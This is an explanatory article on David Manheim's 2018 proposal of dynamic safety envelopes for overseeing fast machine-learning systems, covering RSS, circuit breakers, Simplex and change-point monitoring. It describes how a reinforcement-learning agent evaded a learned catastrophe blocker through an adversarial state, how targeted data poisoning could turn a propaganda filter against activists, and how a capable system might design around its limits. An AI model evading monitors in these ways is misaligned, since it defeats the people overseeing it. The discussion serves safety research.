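# Dynamic safety envelopes: David Manheim's 2018 proposal for overseeing unsafe autonomous systems

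## Why people cannot supervise fast automated systems directly

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018) is a paper of about three pages by David Manheim on how people can keep some control over machine-learning systems that act faster than anyone can follow and that nobody can show to be safe. Manheim submitted it to the preprint server arXiv on 22 November 2018 and introduced it on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers follow AI safety, asking for feedback. At the time he was studying how optimisation goes wrong in machine learning. He had also worked with Paul, Clarke and colleagues on *Improving C2 and Situational Awareness for Operations* (2018), a RAND Corporation report on how the US military handles information. The envelopes paper cites that report's appendix on automation and computational propaganda.

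In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each decision of an automated system, or can stop it, before it takes effect. The policy system is the part that chooses actions, such as the software that decides when a self-driving car brakes or changes lane. A safety envelope is the set of actions or states the system is allowed, as determined by something other than the policy system. For the car, it might include a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. *Safe AI* (2022) divides a system's operating conditions into four regions (known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe, unknown unsafe) and defines the envelope as the known-safe region. The envelope therefore excludes conditions nobody has examined, including many that would be harmless.

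### The dilemma

Machine learning is useful partly because computers, as Manheim points out, run orders of magnitude faster than people. They also often cost far less, make better use of large datasets and react in real time. A system that has to wait for a person before each action runs at the person's speed and loses much of the benefit. If that speed were acceptable, the person could instead pick from an automated menu of pre-defined options, with little need for machine learning. But a system that runs without the person is exposed to failures that its designers already know about.

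How much human approval limits an automated system depends on the system's job. Waiting for approval removes its advantage in reaction time and reduces its cost advantage, but the system can still learn from large datasets. A bank that screens loan applications with software can have an officer sign off on each one, but trading algorithms and missile defence batteries have to act too quickly for that.

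Manheim relies on Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, for the claim that keeping a human in the loop fails in practice. In *Technology Roulette*, published in May 2018 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Danzig argued that military superiority does not amount to security. He wrote that complex, opaque and interacting technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Deterrence does not help, because it discourages enemies but does not prevent mistakes. He judged keeping humans in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit".

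Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with Danzig, gives part of the reasoning. Napoleon could look over the field at Waterloo, but a modern commander looks at a screen on which computers have already combined radar, sonar and satellite data. A person who gets all their data from the machine cannot check it independently. If the software misidentifies construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, the operator has the final say but little time to double-check. If it wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the electrical grid to Russia, a human still decides whether to retaliate, but the decision concerns the wrong country.

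The accidents in the same article illustrate different problems. The clearest example of the speed problem is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot missile shot down a British jet and killed both crewmen because the computer misidentified the aircraft and the operator did not override it in time. The crash of Air France 447, which killed 228 people, began when a sensor glitch switched off the autopilot. A junior pilot then pulled up until the plane stalled, which the normal computerised overrides would have prevented. Those overrides were a safety envelope in the sense above, so the crash is evidence for automatic limits and against sudden handovers to a person.

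Danzig's argument is also broader than Manheim's use of it. Manheim quotes Danzig's description of human decision-makers as "riders traveling across obscured terrain" on beasts they can hardly assess, and applies it to interactions too fast for humans to control. But the description is mostly about the riders' lack of understanding. More time would help an operator who is too slow, but it would help much less if every figure the operator sees comes from the system under review. A proposal that slows oversight to human pace has to address both problems.

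Both worries, about speed and about information, have persisted. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), extends the speed argument to "human on the loop" oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene. It argues that short decision windows and automation bias, the habit of accepting what the machine proposes, turn such oversight into "rubber-stamping". NTI (2025) reports that advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative raised the worry about information. They warned that a human in the loop of nuclear command may be necessary but insufficient if new technology corrupts what that human knows. Manheim (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treats whether meaningful supervision is possible as a question to ask of each deployment.

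### Which systems the argument covers

Manheim distinguishes three levels of automation, following the RAND appendix. Direct automation executes pre-defined actions. Machine learning and narrow AI can act autonomously, but only within a narrow, rigidly defined domain. General AI makes decisions that account for context and reflect an understanding of the domain. Manheim considers only narrow machine learning, because he judges direct automation insufficient and general AI, at the very least, out of reach.

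That view dates from 2018. General-purpose models now act as agents in many domains, which makes the boundary between narrow and general systems much harder to draw. The boundary matters because Manheim grants in a footnote that better systems could remedy the flaws of machine learning, but only if they are contextually aware and generally intelligent.

### Changed context and interacting agents

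A learned model is more likely to be wrong about situations unlike its training data, and an ordinary classifier's output may not show when this happens. Breaking Defense recounts that in a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot confused the white side of a truck with the bright sky. Carmakers can at least test on public roads. Danzig noted that armies can't rehearse what an enemy will do, so their systems will encounter some tactics for the first time in battle. A person on the spot may notice that the situation is new, which is much of the reason for having one there.

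Other automated systems are a further source of novelty. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some settings harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Nobody need intend it. In one of the toy models, each agent $i$ controls a variable $x_i$ and cannot see the others, and all share the goal

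$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is a constant and $T$ a catastrophic threshold. Take $a = 0$ and $T = 10$. Two agents that each push their variable to 4 score 8. A third does exactly the same, the total reaches 12, and the score drops to −12. Fishing fleets can get into this position when each sees only its local stock and the whole population collapses at a threshold none of them can observe.

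Manheim calls this accidental steering. Even simple programs can cause a runaway. The biologist Michael Eisen described two pricing programs on Amazon, each setting its price by a fixed linear rule, that drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to more than $23 million.

The remaining four failure modes in the paper are these:

- Coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals waste resources competing. Scientists who all benefit from one another's research can still lose more to grant-seeking than they gain.
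- Adversarial optimisation, where an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model. In "momentum ignition", a trader makes trades that lure others into buying or selling and profits from the price movement.
- Input spoofing and filtering, where an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake reviews are an everyday example, and data poisoning, the corruption of the data a system learns from, belongs here too.
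- Goal co-option, where an opponent gains access to the computers the victim relies on and changes its reward function, its inputs or its outputs.

Manheim thinks such failures are unavoidable in complex enough systems. An agent that interacts with other agents has to model them, and there are soon too many possibilities for any model to cover. Texas Hold'em without betting has about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ possible situations for two players and $3.3 \times 10^{15}$ for three, and betting adds bluffs and guesses about bluffs. Every agent therefore uses a simplified model, which leaves gaps that other agents can exploit or trigger by accident.

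The argument shows that errors will occur but not how large they will be, and Manheim conceded that the failures seen so far were "minimally disruptive". The real-world evidence is a handful of cases, mostly from markets. Even so, researchers continue to classify the risks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists many, including agents that learn from one another how to game a vote.

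Manheim's multi-agent paper complicates the case for human involvement. He calls human-in-the-loop oversight "already infeasible in many systems" and thinks that even where it is feasible, it is unlikely to prevent exploitation any better than humans themselves do. People fall for spoofed orders too. He also holds that optimisation failures are inevitable for any intelligence, human or machine, because all of them have to simplify, and he expects many of the multi-agent failures to be worse for more sophisticated agents. This is in tension with the footnote in the envelopes paper, where he writes that only general intelligence would cure the flaws.

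### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. Manheim says it is "provably impossible in at least some cases" to build systems that resist such attacks and the other multi-agent failures. He cites Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, for the proof.

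The theorem treats an image with $n$ pixels, each scaled between 0 and 1, as a point in an $n$-dimensional unit cube. A classifier assigns a label to every point of the cube. An image $x$ from class $c$ "admits an $\epsilon$-adversarial example" if some point within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ has a label other than $c$. Let $U_c$ be the highest value of the class's probability density, which the theorem assumes to be finite. It equals 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. If the classifier gives the label $c$ to at most half the cube, then with probability at least

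$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

a random image from class $c$ is either misclassified already or admits an $\epsilon$-adversarial example in ordinary Euclidean distance.

The proof is geometric. The points with other labels fill at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. Here, it implies that the enlarged set covers nearly the whole cube. Only images in the small remaining region are safe, and the class can't have much of its probability there because its density never exceeds $U_c$.

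For a class spread evenly over half the cube, $U_c = 2$, and $\epsilon = 1$ gives a probability of at least 99.94 per cent. This distance is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 56 for a 56 × 56 image. But at $\epsilon = 1$ the formula guarantees nothing once $U_c$ passes about 3,400. In the 3,136 dimensions of such an image, confining each pixel to 99 per cent of its range is enough to raise $U_c$ above $10^{13}$. A larger $\epsilon$ restores the guarantee, but real images are far more concentrated, so the alteration may no longer be small.

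Shafahi and colleagues list ways to escape the bound, including highly concentrated classes and the computational difficulty of finding the adversarial example. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also escape it, although an attacker could still push images into that category. In a system that refers doubtful cases to people, this would flood the reviewers. Their experiments suggest that image complexity matters more than dimension. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 dimensions, were far easier to fool than classifiers for handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

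Later work gives further reason for caution. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that all proofs of this kind rely on most points of a high-dimensional region lying near its boundary. Natural images might lie near the centre, in which case the proofs would not explain why they are so easy to turn into adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. If they are right, a classifier that relied only on robust features might avoid many adversarial examples, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

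So "provably impossible" is correct when a classifier must label every input and the classes are sufficiently spread out. It is unknown whether a propaganda filter or a road-sign reader meets those conditions. Manheim's claim is true because he limits it to "in at least some cases", but the theorem does not rule out robust systems in general. The dilemma still holds, because an operator choosing a system in 2018 had no robust option for complicated images. Attackers had broken most proposed defences soon after publication, including a whole suite presented at a single conference that year.

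### Partnership with machines, and uploaded minds

Manheim also rules out having people work with the machine instead of checking it, wherever the interaction has to happen in real time. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had envisaged computers that augment human thought, and in chess, teams of humans and programs were for a while stronger than either alone. But a chess player can think for minutes about what the program suggests, which the operator of a fast autonomous system doesn't have time to do.

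A person who thought as fast as the machine could supervise it without a safety envelope. Manheim mentions the economist Robin Hanson's "ems", human minds uploaded to computers, which might run fast enough for real-time collaboration, but in 2018 he placed them "squarely in the realm of science fiction". The options he considered realistic all set limits on the system but don't intervene in its individual decisions. They are provable rules, such as those for the spacing of self-driving cars; preset halts, such as stock-market circuit breakers; and limits that people can revise while the system runs.

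## Limits on automated systems before the paper

Manheim calls an envelope derived from a known model of the system "provable limited scope", because the model allows a proof of safety under stated assumptions. His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for the distances a self-driving car must keep and the responses it must make. He calls fixed limits set by rule of thumb "heuristic limited scope", and his example is the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market. He does not cite two relevant precedents, the Simplex architecture from control engineering and a 2017 experiment in which a model learned to copy a human overseer.

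### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) began *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with the difficulty of showing through road tests that a car is safe. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assumed that society would hold machines to one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, that means about thirty billion miles of testing, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They therefore wanted rules that an engineer could verify by proof, whatever policy system the carmaker had built. The policy system can drive the car in any way while the car is inside the envelope, but must respond in a prescribed way when the car leaves it.

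The simplest rule concerns the car in front. Suppose it brakes hard without warning, and the car behind goes on accelerating until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that still avoids a collision is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

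The symbols are:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$, the rear car's response time;
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, the most the rear car accelerates during that time;
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the least it brakes afterwards;
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the most the front car brakes.

The subscript $+$ turns a negative result into zero. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

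Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less, the required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m. On a wet road, where those limits fall to 3 and 6 m/s², the required gap is about 100 m. A car that kept its dry-road setting in the rain would leave a gap 21 m too short in the worst case.

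Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should choose these numbers, and noted that the values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and for human and robotic drivers. The choice trades safety against usefulness. If the rear car must assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, the dry-road gap grows to 135 m and traffic cannot flow normally. If the assumed braking is too gentle, some cars will brake harder than assumed. Suppose the front car in the dry-road example brakes at 10 m/s², a braking rate the same paper uses in another calculation, instead of 8. The gap is then 11 m too short and, in the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 9.5 m/s.

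The proof works by induction. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time, then brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was safe until that moment, and a safe gap by definition leaves room for this response, so the cars do not touch. A stopped car must not set off again until the gap is safe, so the same argument covers the next dangerous episode. Similar rules cover sideways movement, junctions and hidden road users. A car works out a separate constraint for every other car and obeys the strictest, and the definitions ensure that the constraints never conflict.

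The resulting theorem rules out collisions if all road users comply with the rules, which includes staying within the assumed parameters, such as the maximum braking rate. It also assumes that the hardware and software work and that each car perceives the road correctly; the paper treats sensing errors separately, with a probabilistic argument. The guarantee is narrower for a single RSS car among human drivers. It will not hit the car in front, provided that car neither brakes too hard nor reverses. But if it is boxed in on a busy motorway, it cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for a car that never causes an accident, because a car can be sure of never being in one only by staying off the road.

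Manheim writes that agents abiding by the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can be proved to "not ever collide". This is a fair summary of the theorem for a road where everyone complies, but it leaves out the parameters. He also describes the front car's braking limit as a "physically feasible maximum", whereas RSS treats it as an assumption about reasonable behaviour, which a real car may be able to exceed. His paper says that provable envelopes are possible only when the dynamics of the system are fully known. RSS doesn't need full knowledge because it assumes how other drivers will behave, but its proof holds only while they behave that way. Manheim's conclusion that an operator can give a machine-learning system free range inside such an envelope, knowing "that it will act safely", is therefore too strong for roads that the system shares with people.

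*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The project also derived monitors from the formal model to measure how well simulated cars match it. Such a proof can't establish that the chosen braking limits fit real traffic.

### Circuit breakers

Stock markets have no known equations of motion, so their limits are cruder. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the investor website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the current US rules, which depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) before 3:25 pm stops all trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time closes the market for the day. Individual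 shares also have price bands around their average price over the preceding five minutes. If a share's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands move automatically with that average, but their percentage widths come from a fixed schedule.

The thresholds for market-wide trading halts have changed several times, usually after they had worked poorly. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) gives the exchange's own history of these changes. US exchanges adopted the first version in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent in a day. Trading halted if the Dow lost 250 points, then equal to 12 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in 1997,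 but the first halt that October still came after a fall of only 4.54 per cent. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second trigger, at 550 points, then closed the market early after a 7 per cent fall, which SEC staff thought did not justify the closure.

The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998, the lowest at 10 per cent. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded at one cent, but the index never reached the lowest threshold. The present thresholds date from 2012, and the market first hit them in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

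| Date (2020) | Time of 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The rule worked mechanically. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on each occasion, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. In the slowest step, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange heard of each breach on a conference call and then halted share-index futures by hand. This took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

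It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that they did, because prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. The SEC called the evidence "not conclusive" in its 2022 order making the rules permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment*, and said only that the halts did not appear to have done harm. Four days probably can't settle the question, since no one can observe the same days without a halt.

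A halt might even make a fall worse, because traders who expect the market to shut have a reason to sell first, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. Later that year a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that Chinese selling had intensified as prices neared the 7 per cent limit, and recommended moving the lowest US threshold back to about 10 per cent.

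The working group disagreed after studying March 2020. It pointed out that on all four days the index kept falling after the halt, then settled at levels with no obvious connection to 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and stopped short of the 7 per cent threshold. The one member who had also sat on the subcommittee accepted that there was no evidence of a magnet effect. But prices after a halt are only indirect evidence of whether selling speeds up before it. On 16 March the market hit the threshold one second after opening, so traders had no time to see a halt approaching.

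The two findings may be compatible, because traders have more reason to rush when they expect to be locked in overnight than when they expect a 15-minute pause. In China the market was about to close. The SEC notice records a similar suspicion that the prospect of an early close added to the selling after the first halt in October 1997. The working group drew no conclusion about the US 20 per cent threshold, the only one that now ends the trading day, because the market has never fallen close enough to it to provide data.

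All this supports Manheim's view that a limit unrelated to a system's dynamics gives weak assurance. The RSS distance is derived from how cars move, so a car that keeps it can stop in time as long as the assumptions hold. No comparable reasoning shows that a 7 per cent fall in the market is dangerous or that a 6 per cent fall is safe. The market can malfunction well inside the limit, as it did in 2010, or reach the limit for sound reasons, such as news of a pandemic. Manheim's own example is momentum ignition, which persists despite circuit breakers. A manipulator can move one share's price without moving the index much. A heuristic limit does have the advantage of needing no theory of what might go wrong, and the designers of the 2012 rule did not need to foresee a pandemic for it to work in one.

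### A simple controller in reserve

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air the way a market can stop trading. When halting is dangerous, an envelope needs something safe to switch to. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers had developed long before 2018, provides this by pairing a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, described it as a technology from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for safely changing control software while the system is running. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Lui Sha, one of the architecture's developers, explains that the aim is to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

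Sorting a list is a simple example of the idea. A fast new sorting program may contain bugs, but its output is easy to check. If the check fails, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list instead. This guarantees a correct answer and a minimum level of performance, however bad the new program is.

A moving machine has to be checked earlier, while the simple controller can still recover. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues apply this to ACAS X, the US aviation regulator's next-generation system for preventing mid-air collisions, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. Their monitor receives new sensor data at fixed intervals and determines which of several regions the aircraft is in. In the "safeable" region, a safe manoeuvre will still be available at the next decision, so the monitor does not intervene. In the "critical" region, a safe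 manoeuvre exists but has to start immediately, so the fallback controller takes over unless the main system is already following a safe plan. In the "unsafe" region, a collision may not happen, but no available manoeuvre is guaranteed to avoid it.

The proof holds however the main system chooses its actions, so that system can be a neural network or an unpredictable human pilot. The proof relies on a model of how the aircraft involved can move, including delays in the pilot's reaction. Assuming a wider range of behaviour covers more unexpected events, but it also makes the aircraft's future positions less certain, so the monitor has to step in sooner. If events fall outside the model, the controller looks for the manoeuvre that comes closest to meeting the safety condition, but the guarantee is weaker.

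Simplex thus falls under provable limited scope, and the braking that RSS prescribes serves much like a fallback controller. Both need engineers to specify in advance what counts as danger and which response is safe, which no one can do for many of the tasks given to machine learning.

### A learned copy of a human overseer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to do without such a definition. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent normally has to take a disastrous action to learn that it is disastrous, which is a problem when even one disaster is unacceptable. In their scheme, a person watches the agent and blocks any action they judge catastrophic, substituting a safe one and penalizing the agent. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's recorded decisions to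 block or allow actions, then takes over permanently, working at machine speed.

They tested this on three Atari video games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, for about 4.5 hours per game. The catastrophes to prevent were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The researchers chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could always prevent, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. They also set the Blocker to err on the side of blocking.

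Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker still worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Some of the best evidence for keeping a limit outside the policy system comes from a comparison in which agents were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. Those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because agents that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone stopped encountering examples of it and gradually forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

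A learned limit failed in the game Road Runner, where agents can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the picture presumably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The agent had found an adversarial example by exploring, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

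The cost in human time was a further problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t \times r \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $r$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But $r$ was low only because a beginner blunders constantly. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would push it to about 100,000, and the same lesson would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents of the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimate was at least a year. These figures are for 2017 methods, which learned slowly. The perverse relation between a safer agent and a costlier overseer does not depend on the date.

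The scheme also requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene during training, which rules out the fastest of the systems that worried Manheim. A Blocker trained only once becomes outdated as the agent's behaviour changes. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for further rounds, or using anomaly detection to call them when the agent nears an unfamiliar state. In some settings, the system could hold a suspect action until a person had reviewed it at their own pace. This comes close to what Manheim proposed sixteen months later, but it requires a detector that never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

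## The 2018 proposal for limits that change during operation

Manheim proposed the dynamic safety envelope for systems that neither provable nor heuristic limits suit well. Its limits come from outside the policy system, and automated monitoring and human review revise them while the system runs. Manheim describes the idea in a few paragraphs of prose, without an algorithm. It amounts to a cycle:

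1. The policy system acts at machine speed on anything the current limits allow.
2. Separate software monitors the incoming data and the system's behaviour for anything unusual.
3. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system stops to await review, or keeps running but leaves the suspect data out of its training set.
4. People investigate with the help of other automated analyses, then keep, loosen or tighten the limits.

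The central idea is that people can revise the envelope more slowly than the system makes decisions, because they only have to keep up with changes in the surrounding conditions. A person in the loop would have to keep up with the decisions themselves. For example, a propaganda filter might judge thousands of posts a minute while propagandists change tactics every few weeks, so human reviewers could manage the work however fast the filter runs.

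The advantage disappears when conditions also change at machine speed. The Flash Crash of 2010 was over within minutes, too quickly for any committee to revise a limit, so only limits already in force can help in such an event.

The slower pace also partly addresses Danzig's other worry, that operators see only what the machine shows them. Reviewers who have hours can consult data from outside the system under review. But they depend on the monitor to alert them, so they may never investigate a change that it misses.

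### Banning propaganda accounts

Manheim's only example is a program that detects propaganda bots and bans their accounts automatically. The program learns from live data, so the posts it flags help train later versions. An opponent can exploit this by adding misleading features to bot posts that the program will correctly flag as propaganda. For example, an opponent who wants a group of activists banned could have the bots copy the activists' slang. After retraining, the program would associate that slang with propaganda and start to ban the activists.

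Manheim's example is a targeted data poisoning attack, which changes a model's output in a few chosen cases. Some other poisoning attacks degrade a model's performance in general. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". In an early example of data poisoning, researchers wrote spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email, and filters trained on it misclassified more legitimate messages as spam.

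A human in the loop would do little to stop the propaganda attack. A person who had to approve each ban would correctly approve the bans on bots, and would see the damage only when the activists' accounts came up. Any earlier sign of the attack would be in the pattern across many posts, so Manheim suggests change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for detecting when the process producing a stream of data has changed.

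Manheim offers two responses to an alarm and does not choose between them. The program can stop until someone has reviewed the change, but then an opponent can switch off the filter by behaving strangely. Or it can keep running and exclude the suspect posts from training. This keeps out poisoned data, but the filter also can't learn about new propaganda until the review is finished. The envelope might also limit which types of account the program may suspend without human review, which would cap the damage even if the detector missed the attack.

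### How a cumulative-sum test raises the alarm

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard method of change-point detection. It subtracts the normal level and a small allowance for chance variation from each observation, then adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a preset level.

Manheim gives no numbers, so the following case is invented. A filter normally flags 100 accounts an hour, the allowance is 10 and the alarm level is 50. If $x_n$ is the number of flags in hour $n$, the running total is

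$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + x_n - 110), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

Suppose the flags jump to a steady 125 an hour. The total rises by 15 each hour, to 15, 30, 45 and then 60, and the alarm sounds in the fourth hour. By then the filter has flagged 100 more accounts than usual. If the flags instead rise to a steady 108 an hour, they stay 2 short of 110, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds, even though the filter is flagging 192 extra accounts a day.

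Real counts fluctuate by chance. If flags arrive independently at random, an average of 108 an hour would set off the alarm after about four days, and the normal average of 100 would cause a false alarm once in several years. Lowering the alarm level to 20 would catch the jump to 125 in the second hour, but would also cause a false alarm every week or two.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of these methods, treat this trade-off as the central problem in designing such tests. They report a lower limit on the delay. When false alarms are rare, no test can bring its average delay, in the least favourable case, much below

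$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D}$$

observations, where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per observation and $D$ measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. For a shift in the average of normally distributed data, $D$ grows with the square of the shift, so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. The cumulative-sum test approaches this limit when the observations are independent and both distributions are known, which leaves little room for a cleverer test. In practice nobody knows in advance what an attack will look like, so real delays will usually be longer.

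After an alarm, the reviewers have to find out why the flags rose. Manheim suggests comparing the change with shifts in other data sources, which might show that the bots' behaviour is part of a wider trend and not an attack. He cites Mei's *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (2010), which runs a cumulative-sum test on each stream and adds up the results. The method is designed to detect an event as soon as possible when nobody knows which streams it will affect.

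A high sum could come from a large change in one stream or small changes in many, so the reviewers would have to look at the separate totals. According to *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016), the sum is also inefficient when only a few streams change, as would happen in an attack on a single filter. Even a clear comparison can mislead, because an opponent could poison the filter during an election, when bots everywhere change their behaviour, or attack several platforms at once.

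### Who sets the limits

When he introduced the paper, Manheim argued that a system that balances its goal against safety can behave perversely. He thought this should not happen if the safety system is separate and the policy system has no access to it. The 2017 Atari experiments give his argument some support, because penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes.

Separation also allows someone other than the operator to control the envelope. Manheim suggests an industry consortium or a government regulator. For instance, traffic authorities could set safe distances for self-driving cars. He acknowledges that joint decisions have drawbacks, because the parties must agree on what kind of safety they want and how cautious the limits should be.

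US share trading already had an arrangement of this kind. The "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Operating Committee, whose members represent the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulator FINRA, administers moving price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade within 5 per cent of their recent average price, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Software recalculates the bands during trading, while people change the percentages and procedures by filing amendments for the regulator's approval.

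The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) shows how slowly the human part can move. Market turmoil on 24 August 2015 exposed problems with the rules, but the exchanges' corrections did not take effect until November 2017. The exchanges filed the eighteenth amendment on 5 November 2018, seventeen days before Manheim submitted his paper. The amendment made the scheme permanent and introduced quarterly and annual reports on how well the bands work, plus reports after major market events if the regulator requests them.

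The same amendment narrowed the bands for the first 15 minutes of trading, when they had been twice the usual width. The exchanges expected this to prevent trades at mistaken prices, but their data suggested that shares might hit their limits up to four times as often. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted the change as a reasonable balance between preventing extreme volatility and letting prices adjust to news. The people who set the bands have to weigh these aims, so the work does not fall to the trading programs. Separating the limits from the policy system therefore moves the trade-off between safety and usefulness to the people who set the limits, who can at least debate it in public.

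### Objections and replies

Manheim conceded that the approach would not be fully safe. He discussed only one specific way it could fail, in which a sufficiently intelligent system designs its way around the limits.

One objection is that the monitor needs an ability that Manheim says machine learning lacks. He writes that the method "relies on contextual awareness", which he expects only of general AI. The best reply is that the monitor only has to detect a change, and people can work out what it means. A cumulative-sum test, for example, can detect a change without any understanding of propaganda.

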